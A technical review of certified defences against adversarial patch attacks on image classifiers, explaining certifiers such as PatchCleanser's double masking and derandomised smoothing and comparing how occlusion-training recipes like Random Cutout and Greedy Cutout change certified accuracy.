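# Training recipes and certification methods in certified defences against adversarial patches

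## Patch attacks, certificates and the training recipe

An adversarial patch is a contiguous region of an image whose pixels an attacker sets freely to make an image classifier give the wrong label. A certified patch defence combines a classifier with a procedure that proves, for some images, that the classifier will give the right label whatever the attacker puts inside the region. Researchers rank these defences mainly by the share of test images that have this guarantee. That share depends on both the proof method and the training of the underlying neural network. New defences often change both at once.

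### The attack and the threat model

Brown, Mané and colleagues introduced the attack in *Adversarial Patch* (2017), using a printed sticker. VGG16, a standard image classifier, labelled a photograph of a banana on a table "banana" with 97% confidence. With the sticker on the table, it labelled the scene "toaster" with 99% confidence. The researchers had optimised the sticker's pattern over many images, positions, sizes and rotations, so whoever prints it doesn't need to know anything about the scene.

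Most earlier work concerned changes to every pixel of an image, each too small for a person to notice. A patch attacker can instead change a small area in any way, without hiding the change, which is much easier to do with a physical object. In *Certifiably Robust Perception Against Adversarial Patch Attacks*, a survey of 17 certified defences, Xiang, Sitawarin and colleagues (2023) cite stickers that made a classifier mistake a stop sign for a speed limit sign.

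The standard threat model allows one square patch, at any location, with any content, up to a size that the defender knows. Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2021), in *PatchCleanser*, the defence on which much later work builds, write it as follows. Let x be the clean image, and let r be a grid of zeros and ones with the same height and width, 0 inside the patch and 1 outside. The attacker may submit any image of the form

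r ⊙ x + (1 − r) ⊙ x′

where ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel and x′ is any image at all. The grid r may place the square anywhere, including on top of the object. The attacker knows the network's weights and the workings of the defence, and any wrong label counts as a success.

The usual patch sizes are 1%, 2% and 3% of the pixels on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and 0.4% and 2.4% on CIFAR-10, a set of 32 × 32 pixel images in ten classes. Even these small patches allow too many possible attacks to test one by one. A 2.4% patch on CIFAR-10 is a square of 5 × 5 pixels that fits in 784 positions, and in each position its 25 colour pixels can take more than 10^180 combinations of 8-bit values.

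The restriction to squares is less limiting than it seems. Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2020) point out in *Certified Defenses for Adversarial Patches* that an attacker who controls a square can choose to alter only some of its pixels, so a guarantee against the square also covers every shape that fits inside it.

### What the accuracy figures measure

Clean accuracy is the share of unpatched test images that the defended classifier labels correctly. This measure uses the defended classifier because a defence can change predictions even without an attack. Certified accuracy is the share of test images for which the proof procedure shows that the classifier predicts the correct label under every allowed patch.

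Accuracy under the strongest possible attack cannot exceed clean accuracy, since the attacker can always paint the original pixels back in, and it cannot fall below certified accuracy, since the images counted there are proved safe. Its exact value is usually unknown, because an image without a certificate may be vulnerable, or the proof may be too loose to cover it. Li, Xie and Li (2020) draw this distinction in *SoK*, their survey of certified robustness in general.

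The proof procedure also needs the image's true label, so certified accuracy is calculated on a labelled test set. It estimates how well the defence would perform in use, but does not guarantee robustness for each new image. Xiang and colleagues explicitly state that PatchCleanser does not aim to provide such a guarantee.

All of this describes certified recovery, in which the defence must output the right label despite the patch. Certified detection requires only that, for every allowed patch, the defence output either the right label or an alarm. An attacker can therefore set off the alarm at will and stop the defence from classifying anything. That may be tolerable where a person can step in, but PatchCleanser gives the example of a fully autonomous car, which has no driver to take over. Detection is easier to certify, so comparing detection scores directly with recovery scores favours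 the detector. False alarms on clean images should also be counted, but a survey by Xiang and colleagues found that the published clean accuracies of three detection defences left them out.

### What a certificate covers

Before certificates, defenders tested a classifier against the attacks they knew. Chiang and colleagues showed that such tests can be badly misleading. They tested two published defences that try to find and suppress suspicious regions before classification, and confirmed that both held up fairly well against an attacker who ignored this step. When they optimised the attack to account for it, the defences lost most of their accuracy.

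A certificate avoids this contest because it is a proof about every image in a set, regardless of how an attacker might find a harmful one. Any future attack must produce an image, and if that image differs from the original only inside an allowed square, the proof already covers it. Evaluations of certified defences therefore often include no attacks, since the certified accuracy is a lower bound on accuracy under any attack in the threat model.

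The proof covers only attacks within the threat model. A patch one pixel wider than the assumed maximum may succeed, and so may two small patches if the defender allowed for only one. Xiang and colleagues note in the survey that both are realistic on the road, where an attacker can put up several stickers and a patch looks larger to the camera as the car approaches. *Filtered-ViT* (2025) raises a similar objection for medical imaging, where artefacts may be irregular or spread over several regions.

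Defenders can widen the threat model in advance, as PatchCleanser does for pairs of patches and for every rectangle up to a given area. Each widening needs its own proof and lowers certified accuracy because it gives the attacker more options. A certified accuracy means very little unless the patch size and shape are reported with it.

### Four families of certifier

A certifier consists of an inference rule, which labels an image, and a proof procedure, which checks whether the label is safe. *PatchDEMUX* (2025), a defence for images with several labels, explicitly separates the two and notes that the proof procedure runs only during evaluation. Existing certifiers fall into roughly four families.

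Chiang and colleagues built the first certified patch defence using interval bounds. The method lets every pixel in the patch take any possible value and computes, layer by layer, the lowest and highest value each unit of the network could reach. The image is certified if the correct class still scores highest in the worst case at every patch position. The bounds loosen as they pass through the layers, and training a network to keep them tight takes too much computation for images of ImageNet's size.

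*Derandomised smoothing.* Levine and Feizi (2020), in *(De)Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Defense against Patch Attacks*, hide all of the image except a narrow strip or small block, classify what remains, and repeat this for every position. Each classification counts as a vote, and the class with the most votes wins. A patch can touch only a limited number of the strips or blocks, so it cannot change the result if the winning class has a large enough lead.

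*Small receptive fields with robust aggregation.* The receptive field of an internal feature is the part of the input image that can influence it. Xiang, Bhagoji and colleagues (2020) observed in *PatchGuard* that this region measures 483 × 483 pixels in ResNet-50, a common convolutional network. That is larger than the usual input image, so even a small patch reaches most features. They used networks with small receptive fields, so that a patch corrupts only a few features, and combined the features by a rule that detects and discards abnormally large values.

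*Masking.* A masking defence applies a set of masks to the image, one at a time, and compares the resulting predictions. The masks are chosen so that at least one hides the whole patch, wherever it is. The Minority Reports defence (2020) raises an alarm when the predictions disagree. PatchCleanser achieves recovery by adding a second round of masks to work out which prediction to trust, a procedure known as double masking.

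The families overlap. The 2023 survey classifies derandomised smoothing under small receptive fields because each vote depends on a small region. Smoothing restricts the input by hiding pixels, so it can be used to train an ordinary network, while many other defences in that group need a specially built one. *PATCHCURE* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2023) combines two families in one model, with small receptive fields in the early layers and double masking on the resulting features.

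### The parts of a training recipe

Everything that the developers decide before certification starts belongs to the training recipe. It has six parts:

- Architecture determines how the network combines information from different parts of an image, and which certifiers can use it. The PatchCleanser authors tried a convolutional network, a vision transformer (which cuts the image into blocks and relates them to one another by a mechanism called attention) and a network built only from simple fully connected layers.
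- Pretraining determines the weights from which training starts. All three of those networks began with publicly available weights learned on ImageNet.
- Augmentation determines which altered copies of the training images the network learns from. PatchCleanser's default is a form of Cutout: two square masks at random positions, each covering up to about a third of the image. Levine and Feizi train on the same kind of strips and blocks that their certifier uses.
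- The loss determines what training tries to reduce. The ordinary choice, cross-entropy, is low when the network gives high probability to the correct label. Chiang and colleagues compute it from the certifier's worst-case bounds instead, so that training works directly on the certificate.
- The schedule covers the length of training, the learning rate and sometimes the pace at which the task gets harder. For datasets other than ImageNet, PatchCleanser's schedule is ten passes through the data, with a tenfold cut in the learning rate after the fifth. Training on interval bounds is unstable, and Chiang and colleagues therefore start with a perturbation of size zero and enlarge it slowly.
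- Model selection determines which of several trained networks ends up in the results. In their main comparison, Levine and Feizi report the settings with the highest certified accuracy. Somebody selecting for clean accuracy might have picked another network and published a different pair of figures.

For smoothing and double masking, none of these choices can make a certificate false, because the proofs hold for any underlying network, however it was trained. The recipe does affect how many images pass the test, so a different recipe can raise the score of a published defence without changing its mathematics.

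### Where the question comes from

PatchCleanser lists "improving model prediction invariance to masking" as a crucial direction for future work, meaning the network should give the same label whether or not part of the image is hidden. It raises the questions of how to train a network for this invariance and which architectures might have it by design.

In *Revisiting Image Classifier Training for Improved Certified Robust Defense against Adversarial Patches*, Saha, Yu and colleagues (2023) replaced PatchCleanser's random training masks with masks chosen to raise the loss, a method they named Greedy Cutout. They kept PatchCleanser's inference rule and proof procedure, so any change in certified accuracy had to come from the classifier.

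The training recipe can greatly affect certified accuracy. In *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training*, Saxena, Verma and colleagues (2026) tested a ResNet-50 inside PatchCleanser on 2,000 images of German traffic signs, with a patch covering 2.4% of the pixels. Certified accuracy was 4.8% after normal training and 60.0% after training on images occluded by pairs of the defence's own masks. Both runs used the same architecture, pretrained weights and certifier.

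These two results probably overstate the effect of training in general. One mask can hide the small central symbol that gives a traffic sign its meaning, so a network that wasn't trained on occluded signs fails certification on almost every image. The baseline is also weaker than PatchCleanser's default, because it had no occlusion training, whereas Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal use Cutout. Saxena and colleagues trained each network only once, but a gap of 55 points is hard to attribute to chance. From the certified accuracies alone, it could easily be mistaken for a difference between certifiers.

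### Better certifiers or better classifiers

On one reading, the field has progressed because certifiers have improved. Levine and Feizi attribute their advantage over earlier methods to better use of geometry. Because a patch is contiguous, a strip of pixels is less likely to overlap it than the same number of scattered pixels. *PatchGuard* treats derandomised smoothing as a special case of its own framework and attributes its improvement on that method to the new aggregation rule. In *CertMask*, Lyu, Lin and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned their networks with Cutout, as PatchCleanser does, but replaced double masking with a single round of overlapping masks and reported higher certified accuracy. There is also a sound general argument for this view. A loose proof withholds certificates from images whose classification no patch could change, and a certifier that works only with small networks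 or those with small receptive fields limits what training can achieve.

The other reading is that the improvement comes from the classifiers inside the defences. Certified accuracy can never exceed clean accuracy, so a weak network limits the score under any certifier. Both the 2023 survey and *Architecture-agnostic Iterative Black-box Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches* (2023) record that derandomised smoothing improved a great deal when later researchers ran it with vision transformers. The argument fits double masking especially well, because double masking certifies an image exactly when the network labels it correctly under every pair of masks. A network that handles hidden pixels better therefore gets more images certified without a new theorem.

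PatchCleanser can be cited as evidence for the importance of both the certification method and the training recipe. Its certifier was new, and the proof allows it to be used with any classifier. PatchCleanser attributes its large lead over earlier defences to compatibility with state-of-the-art classifiers, which those defences could not use. It compared pretrained, Cutout-tuned networks with older systems at the settings in the older papers, so the certifier and the recipe changed together. The comparison shows that the whole package is better, but not how much each change contributed.

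There may also be no single way to divide the credit between training recipe and certification method. Li, Xie and Li describe robust training as a complement to verification, and if the two work together, a recipe's value will depend on the certifier it is used with. A network fine-tuned for double masking on images with two square holes has not been trained to recognise a dog from a narrow vertical strip, as derandomised smoothing requires. Comparing the two certifiers on that network's weights would therefore favour double masking, even though the recipe is nominally held constant.

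## What each certificate demands of the trained classifier

A certifier runs the network on a finite, fixed set of partly hidden copies of each test image, rather than testing the endless possible patches. It certifies the image if enough of the predictions are right. Certifiers differ in how much of the image they hide and how many wrong predictions they allow, and these two choices determine what training has to achieve.

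### Double masking

PatchCleanser needs a covering mask set: for every patch in the threat model, at least one mask must hide the whole patch. The defender knows that such a mask exists, but not which one it is. The inference rule therefore starts by classifying the image under each mask in turn. It can then return a label by any of three exits:

1. Agreement. If all the one-mask predictions are the same, the rule returns that label.
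2. Consistent disagreement. Otherwise the rule takes each mask whose prediction differs from the majority, leaves it in place and adds every mask of the set in turn as a second mask. If the label stays the same throughout, the rule returns it.
3. Majority. If no dissenting mask passes that test, the rule returns the majority label.

Xiang and colleagues prove that this rule always returns the correct label y, whatever the patch, if the mask set M is covering and the network F satisfies one condition on the clean image x:

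F(x ⊙ m₀ ⊙ m₁) = y for all masks m₀ and m₁ in M

The two masks may be the same one, so the condition includes every single mask.

The proof starts from an arbitrary patched version of x and a mask m\* that hides the patch. The patched and clean images are identical under m\*, so the condition guarantees a correct prediction under m\*, alone or combined with any second mask. The remaining step is to check that no exit can return a wrong label.

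- A wrong label by agreement would mean that every one-mask prediction is wrong. The prediction under m\* is correct, so this cannot happen.
- A wrong label by consistent disagreement would mean that some mask gives a wrong label and keeps giving it under every second mask. One of those second masks is m\*, and with m\* in place the prediction is correct, so the label cannot have stayed the same.
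- If the majority label is wrong, then m\* disagrees with the majority, and the rule tests it in the second round. All its two-mask predictions are correct, so the rule returns the correct label at the second exit and never reaches the third.

The condition now involves only the clean image with parts of it hidden, not the patch, so a finite number of classifications is enough to check it for every possible patch.

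The condition also supports other inference rules, such as the challenger masking described by Xiang and colleagues. When two masks give different predictions, this rule applies both together and discards the mask whose own prediction doesn't match the result. It never discards a mask that hides the patch, because every pair that includes such a mask gives the correct label. Challenger masking needs far fewer classifications in the worst case and has slightly lower clean accuracy. Its certified accuracy is exactly the same, because for a given network and mask set, certified accuracy depends only on the predictions under pairs of masks.

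### Mask size and the number of pairs

A square patch that covers 3% of a 224 × 224 image is about 39 pixels wide. Along one axis, its edge can lie at 224 − 39 + 1 = 186 positions. If the defender places k masks along that axis, each has to deal with its share of the positions, and this share is the stride, the distance from one mask to the next. A mask must be wide enough to hide the patch at every position in its share. This gives

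stride = ⌈(224 − 39 + 1) / k⌉ and mask side = 39 + stride − 1

where the brackets mean rounding up. Three masks per axis give a stride of 62 and a mask side of 100 pixels. Six per axis give a stride of 31 and a mask side of 69. Saha and colleagues use these two grids.

Applying two masks in either order produces the same image, so N masks give N(N + 1)/2 distinct pairs, counting each mask paired with itself. The last row of the table shows the extreme case of a separate mask for every patch position.

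| Grid | Mask side (pixels) | Masks | Distinct pairs | Most of the image a pair can hide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 3 | 100 | 9 | 45 | 39.9% |
| 6 × 6 | 69 | 36 | 666 | 19.0% |
| 186 × 186 | 39 | 34,596 | about 598 million | 6.1% |

With a finer grid, the classifier must pass more tests, but each is easier. Every 69-pixel mask lies inside one of the 100-pixel masks, so any pair of the smaller masks hides only part of what some pair of the larger ones hides. If uncovering pixels never turned a right prediction into a wrong one, the finer grid would certify every image that the coarser grid does. Real networks do sometimes make such errors, but finer grids still certify more images in practice.

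Allowing for two patches makes the tests harder. A pair of masks replaces each single mask, so the condition must hold for every combination of up to four masks, which would mean 66,711 combinations on a 6 × 6 grid. Xiang and colleagues tried this on 500 ImageNet images and certified 45.8% of them against two patches of 1% each, compared with 63.2% against a single patch of 2%.

### Why errors cluster

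Double masking certifies an image only if the network labels every two-mask version of it correctly. Suppose a network labels 99.9% of two-mask images correctly and its errors are independent. The defence would then certify about 51% of images with 666 mask pairs per image (0.999^666), and about 96% with 45 pairs.

PatchCleanser's results imply that a classifier's errors under different masks are not independent but fall mostly on the same images. Its vision transformer has a clean accuracy of 84.8% on ImageNet without the defence. If the model's accuracy under masks were no better than that and its errors were independent, it would certify fewer than one image in 10^47. It certified 62.1% of the images against a 2% patch.

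One reason is that the pairs overlap. Each of the 36 masks belongs to 36 of the 666 pairs, so if one mask hides the only detail that identifies the object, all 36 pairs fail. Another is that some images are hard to classify even without masks. A network that mislabels an unmasked image will probably mislabel it under most pairs of masks too, but that image counts as only one failed certification, however many of its pairs fail.

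Saxena and colleagues mapped a classifier's errors by the position of a mask on traffic signs. They trained a small convolutional network in the normal way and hid part of each sign with a single mask from a 6 × 6 grid. Masks at the border caused errors on about 3% of the images, while the four masks over the centre caused errors on 50% to 59%. The worst mask alone limited certified accuracy to about 41%, and other masks and pairs of masks reduced it to 1.7%. None of the 651 speed-limit signs in the test got a certificate.

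Errors also cluster by class. On ImageNet, Xiang and colleagues found that PatchCleanser certified every image in some classes, such as hamsters and African hunting dogs, but only 4% in others, such as "screen" and the Appenzeller, a Swiss dog breed. Certified accuracy generally rose with the size of the object, but size did not explain all the variation, since screens are rarely small. ImageNet has separate classes for monitors and televisions, and several for similar Swiss dogs, so many of the screen and Appenzeller images were probably ambiguous even before masking.

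Average accuracy on masked images is therefore a weak guide to certified accuracy. A training recipe with an average error of 0.1% over 666 pairs can give a certified accuracy anywhere from 33.4%, if every error falls on a different image, to 99.9%, if each affected image fails on all its pairs.

### Derandomised smoothing

Derandomised smoothing hides much more of the image but tolerates many wrong predictions. Vertical strips that run past the right edge continue from the left, so an image 224 pixels wide gives 224 votes.

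Let the patch be m pixels wide and each strip b pixels wide. If the patch begins at column i, it touches every strip that begins between column i − b + 1 and column i + m − 1. The number of affected strips is therefore

Δ = m + b − 1

In the worst case, the attacker controls all Δ votes. If they all belonged to the leading class and now go to its nearest rival, the leader loses Δ votes and the rival gains Δ, so the lead shrinks by 2Δ. The label is safe if, on the clean image,

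votes for the leading class > votes for any other class + 2Δ

*Certified Patch Robustness via Smoothed Vision Transformers*, by Salman, Jain and colleagues, uses 19-pixel strips against a 32-pixel patch on ImageNet, which gives a Δ of 50. The leading class must then be more than 100 votes ahead, out of 224. Levine and Feizi refine the condition slightly by breaking ties in favour of the class listed first, so a lead of exactly 100 is enough against any class further down the list.

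The number of strips the network must classify correctly depends on how the wrong votes are distributed. If they all go to one rival, the correct class needs 163 votes, or 73%. If no rival gets more than one vote, 102 are enough. Earlier smoothing methods estimated the votes from random samples and usually assumed that all other votes went to a single rival. Counting every strip makes that assumption unnecessary. It also allows the network to abstain on a strip that contains no useful information, or to vote for several classes at once. The proof still holds because a strip affected by the patch can change the count of any class by at most one.

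Smoothing needs a network that is usually right when it sees a single strip, which shows 8.5% of the image. Double masking always leaves at least 81% of the image visible, but its network must classify the image correctly wherever the two 69-pixel masks are placed.

Wider strips show the network more of the image, but the patch touches more of them. At 37 pixels, Δ rises to 68 and the required lead to more than 136 votes. Square blocks can be used instead, with one vote per pixel position, of which the patch can affect Δ = (m + b − 1)². Levine and Feizi compared the two shapes on handwritten digits at settings where the patch could reach a similar share of the votes. The strips contained slightly fewer pixels than the blocks, yet the network classified them much more accurately and strips certified more images, which could not have been predicted from the vote condition alone.

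Salman and colleagues write that the performance of this defence "entirely depends" on accuracy on such mostly hidden images. That is true if accuracy means the full pattern of predictions, but average accuracy isn't enough here either. Three networks could each classify 70% of strips correctly and still certify different shares of images. The first is right on 157 strips of every image, and its other 67 votes all go to one wrong class. Its lead is always 90, which is too small to certify any image. The second also has 157 correct votes per image, but its errors are spread over many classes, and it certifies every image. The third is right on every strip of 70% of the images and wrong on every strip of the rest, so it certifies 70%.

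### Small receptive fields

The same counting argument applies inside a network. Suppose each feature depends on a region r pixels wide, and the regions of neighbouring features lie s pixels apart. A patch p pixels wide can then corrupt at most

⌈(p + r − 1) / s⌉

features along each axis. Xiang and colleagues use this bound in *PATCHCURE* to translate a patch in the image into a block of corrupted features. With s = 1 and r equal to the strip width, it becomes the Δ of derandomised smoothing.

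One of the *PATCHCURE* networks divides the image into 14 columns, each 16 pixels wide, and restricts attention to within each column. A 32-pixel patch can reach at most ⌈(32 + 16 − 1)/16⌉ = 3 of them. In an ordinary ResNet-50, the receptive fields are 483 pixels wide and 32 pixels apart, so the same bound is 17 features per axis. The final feature map has only seven per axis, so the patch may corrupt every feature.

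The step that combines the features must give the right label even if the corrupted features take the worst possible values. Under majority voting, the correct class again needs a lead of more than twice the number of corrupted features. If the network adds up numerical evidence instead, a single corrupted feature could outweigh all the others, so some defences clip each feature's contribution to a fixed range. When the range runs from 0 to T, each corrupted feature can change the difference between two classes by at most 2T, so the clean lead must exceed 2T times the number of corrupted features. Training then has to spread the evidence for a class over many features, because one very strong response, such as to a dog's nose, adds little after clipping.

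*PATCHCURE* applies double masking to the features, so the classifier needs to give the correct label under every pair of feature masks rather than have a large lead. In the example with 14 columns, a mask three columns wide fits in 12 positions, so correct labels on 78 pairs would be enough.

Small receptive fields also make classification harder, even before aggregation. Xiang and colleagues cite a clean accuracy of 54.6% on ImageNet for PatchGuard, against more than 80% for a standard ResNet-50 or vision transformer, and attribute the gap to the limited information in each feature. No aggregation rule that preserved that network's clean predictions could certify more than 54.6% of the images. But this limit applies to one architecture trained with one recipe, and another network with equally small receptive fields might exceed it.

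### What training can change

With any of these certifiers, certified accuracy depends only on the network's predictions for partly hidden images or features, and training can change those predictions.

For masking, Ahmadi, Blum and colleagues (2023), in *Agnostic Multi-Robust Learning Using ERM*, state the target formally. Let U(x) be the set of masked copies of image x. A classifier h should minimise

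E [ max over z in U(x) of 1(h(z) ≠ y) ]

The term 1(h(z) ≠ y) equals 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, so the maximum is 1 if any masked copy is misclassified. E averages this maximum over images. If U(x) contains all the two-mask copies, the average is exactly the share of images without a certificate. The certifier determines U(x), the architecture determines which classifiers are available, and the rest of the recipe determines how close training gets to the best of them.

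Ordinary training on masked images minimises the average error over all masked copies, which does not necessarily maximise the number of certified images. Ahmadi and colleagues give an example with 200 images, 100 masked copies of each, and two available classifiers. One classifier makes 99 errors, each on a different image, so it certifies 101 images. The other makes 100 errors, all on the same image, so it certifies 199. Ordinary training selects the first because it makes fewer errors.

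The classifier in the example is a threshold on a line, which is too simple to get every copy right. If a large network can fit all the masked training images, the two targets agree on the training set. ImageNet networks fall well short of classifying every masked test image correctly, so the mismatch between the targets may matter in practice, but the example cannot show how much.

Ahmadi and colleagues also give a remedy, based on an earlier algorithm. It trains a classifier, raises the weight of the masked copies that the classifier got wrong, trains another, and takes a majority vote over all of them. With enough training data, the share of images without a certificate is then at most twice the best achievable share, plus a chosen tolerance. The method needs a lot of computation, and its guarantee is fairly weak. For 666 pairs and a tolerance of 10 percentage points, the formula gives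 about 20,800 rounds of training, and if the best available classifier leaves 30% of images without a certificate, the bound allows up to 70%. The method is useful in practice for its principle that training should concentrate on the masks that still cause errors. Greedy Cutout applies a version of this principle that needs less computation, training on the masks with the highest loss.

### Where training stops

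The threat model imposes some limits on every recovery defence. For example, two photographs might show different speed-limit signs but be identical outside two patch-sized squares, A and B. Copying square A from the second photograph into the first produces an image that differs from the first only in A and from the second only in B, so an attacker could have made it from either one. A defence must give this image a single label, which is wrong for at least one of the originals, so no certifier or amount of training can guarantee the right label for both.

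Recovery therefore always requires that the class still be identifiable with two patch-sized squares of the image missing. For a 39-pixel patch, these squares cover at most 6.1% of the image. Double masking requires the same with two mask-sized squares missing, which cover up to 19.0% of the image on the 6 × 6 grid and 39.9% on the 3 × 3 grid. The masks are larger than the patch to keep their number manageable. If two images of different classes become identical under some pair of masks, the network must give both masked images the same label, so at most one of the originals can get a certificate.

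In ordinary photographs, the usual cause of failure is that the masks hide the object. Two masks placed two strides apart on the 6 × 6 grid cover an area 131 pixels wide and 69 high, which is enough to hide many objects completely. Saha and colleagues conclude that PatchCleanser cannot certify such images with that mask set. This is slightly too strong, since a network might guess the class from the background, and a correct guess counts. But such guesses are unlikely to be right for every image of a class, and training the network to make them would encourage it to ignore the object. Better training can remove another kind of failure that Saha and colleagues found, in which the masks left recognisable parts of the object visible but a network trained with Random Cutout still gave the wrong label.

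Smoothing has a different limit, which depends on the width of the object. An object w pixels wide appears in w + 18 of the 19-pixel strips. If all the other strips abstain, the object must be at least 83 pixels wide, more than a third of the image, to give the correct class the lead of over 100 votes needed for a certificate. For a narrower object, some strips containing only background must also vote for the correct class. A small bird against a large sky may therefore go without a certificate even if the network recognises every strip that contains part of it.

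Certifiers can also fail to certify robust images because their proofs are loose. Xiang and colleagues tested PatchCleanser with a vision transformer on 1,000 ImageNet images. Certified accuracy was 63.6%, and accuracy was 69.9% against patches that they had optimised on the undefended network at ten locations per image. Accuracy under the strongest possible attack must lie between those figures, so a tighter proof for the same network and inference rule could add at most 6.3 points. Clean accuracy was about 84%, so these patches already defeat most of the images in the 20-point gap between clean and certified accuracy. Only a better network or a different inference rule could recover those images.

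## Experiments that change only the occlusion training

The most direct way to measure what training contributes is to keep the certifier fixed and vary only the network's training. Double masking suits such experiments because its certificate depends only on whether the network labels an image correctly under every pair of masks. If two networks have the same architecture and starting weights, are certified with the same mask set, and differ only in the masks on their training images, any difference in certified accuracy comes from those training masks or from chance variation between runs.

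Training on randomly masked images helps greatly on some datasets, by up to 64 percentage points. Choosing difficult training masks adds less, about four to six points on ImageNet.

### Random Cutout

PatchCleanser's default recipe hides two squares of 128 × 128 pixels at random positions in each 224 × 224 training image. Together the squares can hide up to 63% of an image, while a pair of the certifier's masks hides at most 19% on a 6 × 6 grid against a patch covering 3% of the image. The squares do not follow the certifier's grid and are not deliberately placed over the object. The recipe adds very little computation to training.

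Xiang and colleagues describe this step as optional, and in an appendix they compare networks trained with and without it on six datasets. Four of these have not appeared earlier in this report. ImageNette has ten easy ImageNet classes, Flowers-102 has images of 102 kinds of flower, and CIFAR-100 has small images in 100 classes. SVHN has photographs of house numbers, and the network has to name the central digit. The table gives certified accuracy in per cent, first without Random Cutout and then with it.

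| Dataset | Patch | ResNet | Vision transformer | Fully connected network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNette | 2% | 88.1 → 94.4 | 94.2 → 96.4 | 91.3 → 95.3 |
| ImageNet | 2% | 41.6 → 53.0 | 59.4 → 62.1 | 53.1 → 53.8 |
| Flowers-102 | 2% | 61.0 → 84.8 | 96.3 → 98.0 | 60.3 → 79.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | 2.4% | 39.4 → 78.8 | 77.5 → 89.1 | 62.0 → 78.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | 2.4% | 18.8 → 53.6 | 54.2 → 69.2 | 32.6 → 50.6 |
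| SVHN | 2.4% | 0.9 → 65.3 | 18.4 → 71.7 | 8.8 → 57.0 |

Certified accuracy rose in all 18 comparisons. Clean accuracy rose in 16, stayed level in one and fell by 0.2 points in the other, but it was almost no guide to how much certified accuracy had improved. On SVHN, Random Cutout raised the ResNet's certified accuracy from 0.9% to 65.3%, while its clean accuracy inside the defence rose only from 96.6% to 96.9%.

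SVHN is probably so sensitive because digits have few redundant parts. Hiding the left side of an 8 leaves something close to a 3, whereas a photograph of a dog with its head hidden still shows legs, fur and a tail.

On ImageNet, the vision transformer gained only 2.7 points and the fully connected network 0.7. Xiang and colleagues attribute this partly to the difficulty of training on ImageNet. The comparison is also less controlled than on the other five datasets, where every network needed fine-tuning, with or without masks. The untuned ImageNet networks seem to be the public ones as downloaded, so the tuned versions probably had extra training as well as masks, and the table doesn't show how much each contributed to the gains.

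The training recipe can even change which certifier appears better. Against a 2.4% patch on CIFAR-10, Xiang and colleagues list derandomised smoothing at 56.2% and the best earlier defence, a small-receptive-field network called BagCert, at 60.0%. PatchCleanser certifies 39.4% with a ResNet fine-tuned on unmasked images and 78.8% when Random Cutout is used in training. If the researchers had tested only the normally trained ResNet, PatchCleanser would have appeared worse than both earlier defences on this dataset. That comparison would have been unfair to its double-masking certifier, because derandomised smoothing trains its network on the same kind of strips or blocks that it later classifies.

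On every dataset, the ResNet gained more from occlusion training than the vision transformer did. On CIFAR-10, this narrowed the gap between them from 38.1 points to 10.3, so a comparison of architectures also depends on whether the networks had this training.

### Greedy Cutout

Random masks often miss the parts of an image where occlusion causes errors. If training applied one of the certifier's 666 possible mask pairs, chosen at random, to each image on each pass through the data, any particular pair would have only about a 1.5% chance of being applied to a given image in ten passes. The network can still learn from similar pairs on similar images, but much of the training uses masks that no longer cause errors.

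Saha and colleagues propose training instead on the worst case, the pair of masks that gives the current network its highest loss. This is close to what the certificate requires. The cross-entropy loss is −ln p, where p is the probability the network gives to the correct class. If the loss on the worst pair is below ln 2, about 0.69, then p is above one half for every pair, so the network labels every two-mask copy correctly and the image is certified.

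Finding the worst pair by exhaustive search takes 666 forward passes, or runs of the network, for each training image. ImageNet has about 1.3 million training images, so one pass through the data would need roughly 870 million runs just to choose the masks. Greedy Cutout finds an approximately worst pair in two rounds and then trains on it:

1. Apply each mask in the certifier's set to the image on its own, and keep the mask m₁ that gives the highest loss.
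2. Leave m₁ in place, add each mask of the set in turn, and keep the second mask m₂ that gives the highest loss.
3. Update the network on the image with both masks applied, using the correct label.

If ℓ is the current network's loss and M the mask set, the search computes

m₁ = argmax over m in M of ℓ(x ⊙ m, y)

m₂ = argmax over m in M of ℓ(x ⊙ m₁ ⊙ m, y)

With 36 masks, this takes about 72 forward passes. The search starts over each time the image comes up, because the weights have changed and a different pair may now be worst.

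The greedy search can miss the worst pair of masks. In a photograph of a bicycle, for example, the single mask that raises the loss most might cover the frame, while the worst pair covers the two wheels. The search cannot find that pair because the second round only adds a mask to the one already chosen.

A multi-size version reduces the search to 26 passes. For each of the two masks, it tests the nine larger masks of the 3 × 3 grid, picks the worst, and then tests only the four smaller masks inside it, which takes 9 + 4 = 13 passes. For a 39-pixel patch, the two grids fit together exactly because two 69-pixel masks placed 31 pixels apart span the 100 pixels of a large mask. The search misses the worst small mask when it lies outside the worst large one.

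Even 26 additional forward passes make a training step take roughly ten times as much computation. An ordinary step has one forward pass and one backward pass, and the backward pass takes about as much computation as two forward passes. Random Cutout and Greedy Cutout therefore use different amounts of computation even when they run for the same number of epochs (complete passes through the training data).

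### Gains over Random Cutout

On ImageNet, with 36 masks and a 3% patch, Saha and colleagues raised a vision transformer's certified accuracy from 58.1% to 62.3% by replacing Random Cutout with Greedy Cutout. That certifies about 2,100 more of the 50,000 validation images, far more than sampling error would explain. A ResNet gained 5.7 points on the same test and 12.0 points on SVHN.

Saha and colleagues themselves trained the baselines from which these gains are measured. PatchCleanser's published results cover the same three settings, so they provide a check on how strong those baselines were. The table gives certified accuracy in per cent.

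| Test | Random Cutout, Xiang and colleagues | Random Cutout, Saha and colleagues | Greedy Cutout |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, 3% patch, vision transformer | 59.0 | 58.1 | 62.3 |
| ImageNet, 3% patch, ResNet | 50.0 | 50.9 | 56.6 |
| SVHN, 2.4% patch, ResNet | 65.3 | 55.5 | 67.5 |

On ImageNet, the two sets of baselines agree to within a point. Measured against the published figures, Greedy Cutout would still gain 3.3 points with the transformer and 6.6 with the ResNet. On SVHN, its gain would shrink from 12.0 points to 2.2, because two groups using nominally the same recipe got results almost ten points apart. Details of training evidently matter a great deal on this dataset, so the ImageNet results are much better evidence for Greedy Cutout.

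On ImageNet, a better training recipe also made up for most of the ResNet's disadvantage against the transformer. The ResNet was 7.2 points behind when both networks were trained with Random Cutout. When trained with Greedy Cutout, it came within 1.5 points of the transformer trained with Random Cutout.

Greedy Cutout lowered the transformer's clean accuracy from 83.1% to 82.0%, or about 550 fewer correct classifications among the 50,000 images. Among the images that the model classified correctly without a patch, the share with a certificate rose from 69.9% to 76.0%.

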